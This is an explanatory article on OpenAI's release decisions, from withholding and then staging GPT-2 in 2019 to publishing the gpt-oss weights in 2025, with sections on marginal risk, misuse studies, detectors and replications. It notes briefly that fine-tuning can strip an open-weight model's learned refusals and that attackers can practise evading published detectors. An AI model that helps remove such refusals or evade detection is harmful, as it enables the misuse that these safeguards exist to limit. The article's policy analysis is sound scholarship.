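# OpenAI's path from the staged release of GPT-2 to the open-weight gpt-oss models

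## What are open weights, and which models has OpenAI released?

OpenAI, an American artificial intelligence company that began in 2015 as a nonprofit, makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT series of language models. A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it in stages. For almost six years after that, the company kept its flagship language models on its own servers, where customers could use but not copy them. In August 2025 it published two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. Each download consists mainly of a very large file of numbers called the model's weights.

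### What a downloader gets

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To predict the next word, a language model turns the text so far into lists of numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next word. The model is a function f(x; w), where x is the input text and w is all the weights. Much of the general design of f is public knowledge. The expensive part is training, the search for values of w that make the predictions good.

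According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. OpenAI stores most of the weights in a compressed format of 4.25 bits each, so the model fits in a file of about 61 gibibytes and runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model has 20.9 billion weights and needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Both are free to download, so people with modest equipment can have a copy of a model that few organisations could afford to train.

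That stranger can then run the model privately. OpenAI states on its help page for the models that it does not receive or process the data users send to a copy on their own machines. A hospital or a bank might want the model for this reason. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists early partners including AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. Their trials ranged from hosting the models on their own premises for data security to fine-tuning them on specialised data.

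Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data or tasks. It adjusts the existing weights to change how the model behaves, and it needs far less computation than training from scratch. It can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. OpenAI trains its models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a crime, but these refusals are learned patterns in the weights, so further training can weaken or erase them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the dangers of gpt-oss, acknowledges that determined attackers may fine-tune an open-weight model to get past its refusals or train it directly for harm.

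ChatGPT also has safeguards beyond the model's refusals, in software that runs on OpenAI's servers. Someone who downloads gpt-oss gets none of these. A company that wants equivalent safeguards has to build them, and a person with bad intentions can leave them out. The models come under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows people to use, change and pass them on, even commercially. OpenAI adds a usage policy that sets limits, but it cannot see what happens on private hardware, and its help page asks members of the public to report violations through a form.

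### How open weights differ from open source and from API access

The Reuters article *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (Singh, 2025) distinguishes "open weight" from "open source", though people often use the terms interchangeably. An open-weight model comes with its trained parameters, which are w in the notation above. An open-source model also comes with the complete source code, training data and methods, which are the means of producing w again.

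By this definition gpt-oss is open-weight but not open source, because OpenAI did not release its training code or datasets, as UNU's *OpenAI's Strategic Shift* notes. OpenAI did publish some supporting software, including example code for running the models and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments that the model processes. The missing data matters for safety as well as for research. For example, OpenAI states that it filtered hazardous biological material out of the training text, but outsiders can only test how the finished model behaves and cannot inspect the text to see how well the filter worked. When OpenAI's help page addresses whether the models are open source, it gives "open models" and "open-weight" as the company's preferred terms, but OpenAI introduces the smaller model as an "open-source language model" on Hugging Face, the website from which most people download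 such models.

API access is the main alternative to publishing weights. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. The customer chooses the input and sees the output but has no access to the weights. The same is true of ChatGPT, where users type into a chat window instead. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only through its API and ChatGPT, as Neowin's *OpenAI is finally releasing an open weight model* explained when the company announced its change of plan.

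A developer that offers a model through an API can watch for abuse, tighten the safeguards after launch, and close accounts, because every request passes through its servers. OpenAI (2024) gave an example in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency then reviewing policy on open weights. OpenAI and Microsoft had found state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the hackers had had the weights, they could have run the models on their own machines without dealing with the company at all. The hackers still used the models for a time, which shows that an API doesn't prevent misuse but gives the developer a chance to notice it and respond.

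OpenAI cannot withdraw a model's weights once people have downloaded them, because it cannot delete their copies. According to the gpt-oss model card, the company also cannot add safeguards or revoke access after release. A firm that hosts a downloaded model in its own data centre can still monitor its customers, but a customer who dislikes the supervision can run the model on private hardware instead. This is the central difference between publishing weights and offering access through an API. A company that starts with an API can publish the weights later if its fears prove groundless, but it cannot reverse that decision.

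The same permanence is part of the appeal of open weights. A researcher who has the file can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, and a business doesn't have to worry that its supplier will change or withdraw the product. In its comment, OpenAI listed research on models' internals, use on personal devices and creative modification among the benefits it had seen. NTIA (2024) similarly wrote that open weights may spread the benefits of AI faster and speed up safety research, but may also increase the scale and likelihood of harm.

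### Absolute and marginal risk

Estimates of the harm a release could do depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a hardware shop starts selling bolt cutters. The absolute risk is all the bicycle theft its customers could commit with them, regardless of what other shops sell. The marginal risk is the additional theft that happens because this shop sells them too. If two shops on the same street already sell the same tool, the marginal risk is close to zero, even though the cutters can cut every lock in town. If no other shop sells anything similar, the two risks are nearly the same.

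Absolute risk is the harm an AI model could enable, regardless of what else is available, while marginal risk is the harm its release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Both measures are defensible, but each has a weakness. A company that considers only absolute risk may withhold a model without protecting anyone, because people with bad intentions will use a rival's. With marginal risk, the baseline rises as companies release more capable models, so a series of releases that each seem to add little risk can together add a lot.

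Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to a dangerous level of capability, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. It answered no to both. The thresholds for the dangerous level come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking AI capabilities that could cause severe harm, which covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level when it could significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and it then needs tighter security and, in the biological, chemical and cyber categories, safeguards against misuse before outsiders may use it.

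The distinction between the two kinds of risk is less clear in practice. The "High" threshold looks absolute, but it depends on whether a model increases *existing* routes to harm, so it includes a comparison with the world as it is. The policy may also change, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (August 2026) that a new version was in preparation.

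### OpenAI's releases since 2019

The table lists the models that matter most for the history of OpenAI's release policy. OpenAI described its release choices up to GPT-4 in its comment to the NTIA. The two releases after gpt-oss are gpt-oss-safeguard, covered in Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*, and Privacy Filter, whose date comes from the model card by OpenAI (2026).

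| Date | Model | What it does | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Writes text | Weights, in stages from a small version to the full one |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Writes text | API |
| 2021 | CLIP | Matches images with descriptions in words | Weights |
| 2022 | Whisper | Turns speech into text | Weights |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | Writes text | ChatGPT and API |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | Reason step by step and write text | Weights |
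| Later in 2025 | gpt-oss-safeguard, in two sizes | Judges whether text breaks a policy that the user supplies | Weights |
| April 2026 | Privacy Filter | Finds and masks personal details in text | Weights |

The gpt-oss models were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, but OpenAI had released the weights of CLIP and Whisper in between. Its launch announcement mentions both and calls gpt-oss its first open-weight *language* models since GPT-2. News coverage in August 2025 often omitted this qualifier and described gpt-oss as OpenAI's first open model since GPT-2. *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First ‘Open’ AI Models Since 2019* (Jackson, 2025) does so, as does *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025), which also dates GPT-2 to 2020.

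Between 2019 and 2025, OpenAI continued to publish the weights of some models while it held back others. Quality alone did not decide which, since the company counted CLIP and Whisper, both of which it released, among its state-of-the-art work. It held back its general-purpose text generators, which it thought were the easiest to misuse in unforeseen ways and which it also sold. The pattern therefore fits a policy of caution and a policy of protecting revenue about equally well.

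The change in 2025 did not extend to OpenAI's best models. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b came close to o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models, on core reasoning tests. Goldman noted that the technology behind the company's most advanced systems, including the forthcoming GPT-5, stayed secret. OpenAI still withheld the weights of its best models in the autumn of 2026, when it released GPT-6 in ChatGPT and sold GPT-6.1 Sol by the token, the unit of text by which API customers pay. Privacy Filter, by contrast, is a small, specialized model with 1.5 billion weights that labels text but does not write any, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. The word "reversal" therefore applies only to the decision whether to publish the weights of a capable general-purpose language model at all.

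### Why a company might change course

A company can reverse such a decision because it learned something, for instance that the harm it feared did not occur or that a new test came out well. It can also do so because its rivals acted and it began losing customers, influence or recruits by staying closed, or because a government wanted it to. These reasons can combine, and all three were evident on the day OpenAI launched gpt-oss. The company wrote that its safety test results had informed the decision to release. Goldman called the launch a strategic response to competition from open models, and recalled that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in January 2025, after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness. Altman welcomed an open set of AI tools "created in the United States, based on democratic values",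 which heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models* read as an allusion to Chinese competitors.

The causes are hard to separate for two reasons. First, a safety test can permit a release without being the reason for it. Second, under a marginal standard of risk, which counts only the harm a model would add to what is already possible, each capable open model that DeepSeek or Meta publishes lowers the risk of OpenAI releasing its own, while also increasing the commercial pressure to do so. The question is how much each cause contributed to each decision between 2019 and 2025, and whether OpenAI would have decided differently if its tests had come out badly, its rivals had stayed closed or Washington had shown no interest.

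## Why did OpenAI withhold GPT-2 in 2019?

OpenAI's founders discussed sharing less of their research three years before they withheld GPT-2. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the organisation's launch, its co-founder and donor Elon Musk forwarded his colleagues an email warning that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, replied within the hour that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He took the "Open" in the name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, even if the organisation did not share the science, and Musk replied "Yup".

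OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in response to a lawsuit from Musk. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) reports that he had accused the company of abandoning open-source technology and becoming, in effect, a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. The main text of OpenAI's post cuts Sutskever's last sentence short. The full version, in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, adds that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Sutskever therefore saw openness partly as a way to hire researchers, and expected it to stop being useful eventually.

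Sutskever was concerned about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system improves so fast that people have no time to respond. He worried that if OpenAI published everything, an unscrupulous person with enough hardware could build an unsafe system of this kind. GPT-2 raised a much more modest worry, that people would use fairly ordinary AI to deceive or attack others. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by OpenAI staff and academics, had described this risk. It also discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons, but left the question open.

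Soon afterwards OpenAI adopted a Charter, a statement of its principles. The Charter committed OpenAI to publishing most of its AI research for the time being, but said the organisation expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". According to Shevlane's thesis *Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, no other prominent laboratory was making this argument in public. Because OpenAI had stated the principle before it had a case to apply it to, it is unlikely to have invented its safety reasoning for GPT-2's launch, though this does not show that GPT-2 was a good case for applying it.

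### What GPT-2 could do

GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier OpenAI model called GPT. *Better language models and their implications*, OpenAI's announcement of 14 February 2019, described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To find pages worth reading, the researchers followed links from the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three points from users.

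GPT-2's samples impressed people most. Given two sentences about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued them as a news story that included a biologist named Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself, changed topic abruptly or described fires burning under water.

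OpenAI also reported scores on standard tests. Several of them use perplexity, which measures how badly the next word surprises a model. If a text has N words and the model gave the i-th word a probability of pᵢ before seeing it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ ).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always splits its probability evenly among ten words, one of them correct, scores 10. On LAMBADA, a test in which the missing word depends on a long passage, GPT-2 scored 8.6. The previous record was 99, and people score between 1 and 2. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48 against the previous record of 18.3. In the later dispute, one side could cite the large improvement on LAMBADA and the other the small improvement on WikiText-103.

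### What OpenAI feared and what it held back

OpenAI listed four malicious uses of GPT-2: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing. It released a technical paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

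OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months. It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, but argued that withholding the weights would limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to talk.

The evidence of danger came mostly from people at OpenAI playing with the model. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit around the turn of the year and being startled by how good the model had become. Colleagues who saw such samples grew more worried. The closest the announcement came to a test of misuse was an example showing that OpenAI could fine-tune GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and then have it write reviews with a chosen star rating. Nobody had measured whether a propagandist or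 a fraudster would achieve more with GPT-2 than without it.

Politics influenced how the staff saw these samples. Cameron remembered people saying that OpenAI should not release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018, and another interviewee mentioned the misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections. Competition with Google also played a part. In January 2019, Google researchers published a blog post about a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed generating realistic long articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and others concluded that Google would soon release such models in the usual way, and that OpenAI should frame the subject first.

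Cameron also called the decision "a symbolic thing". OpenAI wanted to show that a laboratory could depart from the default of publishing everything, and GPT-2 gave it an opportunity. The people recalling this have an interest in how the episode looks, but their accounts are not especially flattering, and they fit the hesitant wording of February 2019. They did not list revenue among their motives, and they described a competition over who would set the terms of the discussion.

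### How a partial release became a staged one

In February OpenAI announced no schedule for the larger versions, and Shevlane points out that the policy at first looked like a "partial release". OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update to the announcement, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time. The dates and sizes below come mainly from OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). The exact day of the last stage comes from The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019).

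| Date in 2019 | Parameters in the newly released model | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A dataset of text written by all four versions |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report, and a template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, and a program for detecting GPT-2's output |

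(OpenAI's earlier documents give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI planned to learn from each released version before deciding on the next. It would watch how people used the model, look for signs of misuse on public forums, and consult outside experts. Selected partners would study the larger versions under contract before their public release. The pauses were also meant to give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to become more suspicious of what it read. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change this.

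Releasing a smaller model first may not give OpenAI any warning of how people would abuse the full model. If the full model is dangerous because its text is more coherent, a smaller, less coherent model may not attract abusers. The most capable abusers, such as state agencies, are also the least likely to discuss their plans on a public forum.

Besides observed misuse, OpenAI considered what other groups could build. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May partly because many groups could already train a system as capable. This was an argument from marginal risk, a term that became common in debates about open models only years later. By November other organisations had published larger models than GPT-2, and OpenAI said it had kept to its "original staged release plan", which dated from three months after the decision to withhold the model, to give the field a complete test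 case.

### The charge of hype

Researchers immediately quarreled over the announcement. Matt Gardner, a language-processing researcher, complained on Twitter that journalists had received early access under an embargo while no researcher that he knew of had seen the large model. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, jokingly asked whether people should stop having babies, since every new human could also spread fake news. Both posts appear in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, which confirms the embargo and accuses OpenAI of manipulating the press, intentionally or not.

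Gardner was right that OpenAI had planned the coverage, but the plan was to draw attention to the technology's risks. On the day of the release, OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, explained the approach in the 80,000 Hours interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*. He compared OpenAI to a lawn mower manufacturer that opens its press campaign by announcing that its mower leaks oil. Journalists thought the risks of AI received too little coverage, so OpenAI offered them a story about risk and hoped for a better discussion.

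The public heard that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release." OpenAI's announcement does not contain that phrase, and its representatives later said they had been unsure whether the model was safe, which is different from knowing it was dangerous. Headline writers are partly to blame, but The Next Web fairly argues that OpenAI mixed news of one model with a general argument about publishing AI, and that readers could hardly separate the two.

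Other critics thought the model was nothing special. One researcher remarked sarcastically that GPT-2 had beaten the WikiText-103 record by 0.8 and so must now be dangerous. The figure is correct, but it is the comparison least favourable to GPT-2. The earlier record-holder had been trained specifically on WikiText-103 and GPT-2 had not, although some of the test text overlapped with GPT-2's training data. On LAMBADA the improvement was more than tenfold. The critics had a stronger case about the method, since GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a known design.

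According to Shevlane, the suspicion of hype was hard to dispel partly because a laboratory has to justify holding a model back by arguing that the model can do something new. That argument sounded like boasting, even when the worry was sincere, because researchers compete for credit and academics already resented the publicity that industrial laboratories could command.

### Photoshop and the flood of comments

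Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, made a fuller case for release in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang separated destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Zhang argued that knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but a deception loses most of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop, which anyone can use, has done society little harm. On this view, letting everyone try GPT-2 was the best defence against it.

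Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that the main threat was the volume of text GPT-2 could produce. Astroturfing means faking popular support, for instance by posting thousands of comments under invented names. When someone did this during an American consultation on internet regulation, the fake comments were detectable because they followed nearly identical templates. GPT-2 could word each one differently. Scepticism is little help, because readers who know that some comments are fake still can't tell which ones, and may distrust the real ones too.

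Zelikman identified a real gap in the Photoshop comparison, but the reply described a possible use of GPT-2, and in February 2019 no one had shown a campaign that used it that way. Short comments were also a more plausible use than long articles because the model often failed to stay coherent. Zhang had argued that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse and that the company had picked flattering ones. Part of that argument weakened when Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed out that Zhang had linked to the wrong set of raw outputs. Zhang added a correction saying that the right ones came much closer to the selected samples.

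Zhang's other objection was that withholding the model would hurt research, because researchers build on each other's code and models and need access to check remarkable claims. OpenAI could rely on its reputation to be believed, but a less honest laboratory might copy its secrecy. The harm to research was certain, unlike the harm from misuse, which was speculative. Releasing the small model and the paper reduced the harm to research only partly, because the most important claims were about the large model. As a compromise, Zhang suggested that OpenAI commit to releasing the model on a fixed date if it really feared a fast-moving attacker. OpenAI never committed to a date. It eventually released the full model, but not all of its training data.

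### Who could afford a copy

Withholding a model's weights protects people only from those who cannot train a similar model themselves. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, estimated how much that training would cost. OpenAI had trained its previous model on eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard assumed it would need eighty processors, or ten rented servers at $7.34 an hour each. A month of that would cost roughly $53,000, which Howard doubled to about $100,000 to allow for mistakes. Shevlane later put the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000.

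Either sum would stop a prankster or a small-time spammer, but not a foreign government, which Howard considered the most likely serious abuser. The people who might build defences also often had less money than the attackers. Zelikman sided with OpenAI but conceded that those with the most to gain from the model could replicate it, and expected a copy to be online within a few months.

Howard nevertheless saw value in the delay. In computer security, someone who finds a flaw is expected to warn those affected before publishing the details, and an attack that arrives without warning is called a zero-day. Releasing GPT-2 at once would have been similar to a zero-day, and Howard did not want releases without warning to become normal in AI. The comparison is limited because a software company that receives a warning can write a patch, but in February 2019 no one had a comparable fix for fluent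 fake text, and OpenAI's first announcement assigned nobody to make one. The partnerships it announced in May partly filled that gap. After setting out both sides, Howard wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

### Practising before it mattered

OpenAI's defenders also made an argument that did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI and lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use, noted in the 80,000 Hours interview that laboratories had often kept models private. OpenAI had gone further by explicitly citing misuse as its reason and inviting debate, so that other laboratories might adopt the practice as a norm. His colleague Amanda Askell added that people who disagreed could at least see OpenAI's reasoning. Zelikman likewise thought it better to have the debate over a model with limited consequences than to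 wait for one with grave consequences.

This reasoning holds even if others could copy GPT-2, since a rehearsal can be useful even if it protects no one. But if a laboratory raises the alarm over a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, people may discount the next warning, a drawback that supporters said less about. Headlines calling GPT-2 "too dangerous" made that more likely. They also obscured a real advance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called one such headline overwrought, but she compared the step from an older text generator to GPT-2 to going from a dripping tap to Niagara Falls.

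Clark returned to the decision five years later, after moving to OpenAI's rival Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20. In the passage Willison quotes, Clark maintained that well-founded forecasts of harm eventually come true, but admitted to a poor record of judging when, on what scale and how severely. Clark saw this as a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy.

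## What did the staged release of GPT-2 find out?

In the nine months between the first and last releases of GPT-2, OpenAI gathered evidence about the misuse it had warned of. It built a detector for the model's output, watched online forums and gave four outside institutions access to the full model before the public had it. Cornell University studied how credible the text seemed to readers, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was to study bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was to study whether fine-tuning made the output harder to detect.

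The final report by Solaiman and colleagues (November 2019) contains no results from Oregon or Texas, so OpenAI released the full model without published findings from half of its partners. The partners also needed OpenAI's approval to publish. The Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later noted that auditors in a staged release may seem to risk losing access if they share unflattering results. It suggested that a neutral board should choose who gets a model early.

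### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether people would believe news stories written by GPT-2. In results that OpenAI reported in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's stories credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, to imitate a propagandist who generates many stories and keeps the good ones. With hand-picked samples, readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two larger versions about 75%.

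Another survey compared the model sizes on a ten-point credibility scale, with 200 respondents for each model. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so it could easily be due to chance.

OpenAI drew two different lessons from Cornell's work. In August, in the post that released the 774-million version, it wrote that the early results, along with similar ones from another laboratory, made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". In November it wrote that the new scores made it more inclined to release the full model, because the gain over the 774-million version seemed low. The August remark concerned absolute risk, since readers believed a lot of the text, while the November one concerned marginal risk compared with a model that OpenAI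 had itself published eleven weeks earlier. A staged release can lead a developer through a series of steps that each look small next to the one before. Measured against the 355-million version, the gain would have been 0.84 points instead of 0.19.

The survey was also narrow. All the stories came from a single news prompt, so the scores may not hold for other subjects. Respondents judged whether a story was credible, not whether it changed their minds. And a survey about single articles could not address the worry that GPT-2 would let one person post thousands of differently worded comments.

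### Fine-tuning on extremist material

Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The researchers then generated about 50 outputs for each and checked whether automatic detectors could recognise them as synthetic. The fine-tuned models produced propaganda for each ideology, and the detectors did worse on it than on ordinary GPT-2 text. OpenAI concluded that detectors could still give an expert reasonable suspicion that somebody was generating text by machine.

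Middlebury's work was the most direct evidence of danger from the staged release, because researchers had carried out a use that OpenAI had only imagined. It did not show how much an extremist group would gain. Such groups already have people who write propaganda, and 50 samples per ideology cannot show whether synthetic propaganda would recruit anyone. The findings did not change OpenAI's plan to release the full model, understandably, since anyone could already fine-tune the smaller versions in the same way.

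### The detector

OpenAI made a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an existing language model suited to classifying text, to distinguish the full model's output from the human-written web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95% of the full model's output. Its accuracy depended heavily on the sampling method, which is how the generating program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Training the detector on text from several sampling methods made it more reliable. Larger models' output was harder to classify, but training a detector on it also made the detector more accurate on text from smaller models.

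A rate of 95% sounds better than it is. Let p be the share of posts on a website that GPT-2 wrote, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human posts that it flags by mistake. The fraction of flagged posts that really come from GPT-2 is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f).

If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the website's posts and the detector is right 95% of the time about both GPT-2's posts and people's posts, only 16% of the posts it flags are GPT-2's, and people wrote the rest. If the detector is right 99.9% of the time, 91% of its flags are correct. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and it said in November that its detector was not accurate enough to use alone. It recommended combining the detector with human judgment, public education and metadata, such as when a post was made and from which account.

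OpenAI gave the detection of generated text as a reason for publishing the full model's weights. This argument has some merit because defenders with the weights can fine-tune the model or change the sampling method and see what gets past their detectors. They could not do this with the fixed collection of outputs that OpenAI had published in May. In the same post, OpenAI conceded that attackers could use the published detector to practise evading it.

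### The copies

While OpenAI and its partners studied GPT-2, other groups replicated it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them.

The best-documented system of this kind was Grover, built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes the system, which has GPT-2's architecture and a largest version of the same size, 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 120 gigabytes of news, so that it could write an article to match a given headline, date and website name. Three paid raters scored each article for trustworthiness, with 100 articles of each type. Text from propaganda websites scored 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewritten versions scored 2.42. Grover did not match human journalists when it imitated reputable news, so the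 result shows mainly that it wrote better than propagandists, which is a low standard.

Grover was also good at detecting articles it had generated. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, the best detector built on another model classified articles correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% for one built on Grover. The 92% result came from a favourable case for the defender, because the generator and detector were snapshots of the same model from slightly different points in its training. A real defender might not have the attacker's model. Zellers took this as a reason to publish, and argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that withholding research prototypes hampers defence more than attack. The largest Grover had cost only $35,000 to train, and a serious adversary could afford something bigger. Zellers also thought that existing models were too weak to do much damage, since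 keeping their output on topic took a lot of human labour. Even so, the team published only the smaller versions at first, and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking who they were.

Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had far less money. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the replication took about 200 hours and €600 to €800, plus free computing power from a Google research programme with few formalities. On 6 June 2019 Leahy published a long essay in favour of releasing the copy, and planned to release it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

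A week later Leahy announced that he would not release it. Three OpenAI employees had talked with him for an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, then persuaded him with an argument that hardly depended on GPT-2. Leahy explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that somebody will eventually build something dangerous, and by then researchers must be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. If they mock or outpace anyone who delays a release, cautious researchers will be at a disadvantage. Leahy still stood by most of what he had written in favour of publishing.

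His copy performed much worse than GPT-2. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) gives its perplexity as 109.47 on LAMBADA, against GPT-2's 8.63, and 43.79 on WikiText-2, against 18.67. Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest one OpenAI had released. But he thought its faults were easy to fix and that others could use it as a shortcut to a better model. His decision protected almost nobody directly, and he agreed when a commenter called it symbolic. An amateur could get enough computing power to attempt a replication, but OpenAI's published description was not enough for him to succeed the first time.

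Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* in August 2019 that they had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model by adapting Grover's code, with no earlier experience in language modelling. They collected their own training data from web pages linked on Reddit, as OpenAI had, and Google provided about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Their model's perplexity was similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They put the weights online, along with a web page where anyone could generate text.

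After that, withholding GPT-2 could achieve much less. Let H be the harm that people would do with the full model if OpenAI published it, and let s be the share of that harm they could do anyway with a substitute. Withholding then prevents

H × (1 − s).

The misuse studies examined how much harm GPT-2 could do. As others replicate a model, more of that harm can happen without the original, so withholding it prevents less. If replicas could do all the same harm, withholding the original would have no benefit, however large the harm. It would still hinder researchers who lack the original model. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

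In practice s was below 1, because similar perplexity does not guarantee equally good long articles, and some people who would have used a famous model from OpenAI would never have heard of the students' version. But people who could not train a model themselves could now download one. Withholding had kept a comparable model out of public hands for about six months after the February announcement.

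Those months might have been shorter if others had not also held back. Hugging Face declined to release a large GPT-2 model, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a small version of its text generator. This is some evidence that OpenAI's example influenced others, which had been one of OpenAI's aims. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that the staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a precedent.

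### From "no strong evidence" to release

OpenAI published the full model on 5 November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had found people on forums discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that these people showed little technical understanding and that their interest faded after the publicity in February. They acknowledged that such monitoring was unlikely to reveal what governments and skilled criminals were doing.

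How reassuring such silence is depends on how likely the monitoring was to notice misuse. Call the probability of misuse before looking q, and the chance that the monitoring would have noticed it d. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of misuse is

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose that q is 30%. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 8% if the monitoring would have caught 80% of cases, but only to about 28% if it would have caught 10%.

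For a beginner who asked for help or advertised a spam tool on a public forum, d may have been fairly high. For a competent propagandist, it was probably close to the lower figure. OpenAI could not watch what people did with downloaded weights, nor could it see the accounts behind social media posts, as the companies running those sites could. The generated text carried no label, and a reader suspicious of a product review would have needed a detector that OpenAI considered too inaccurate to rely on.

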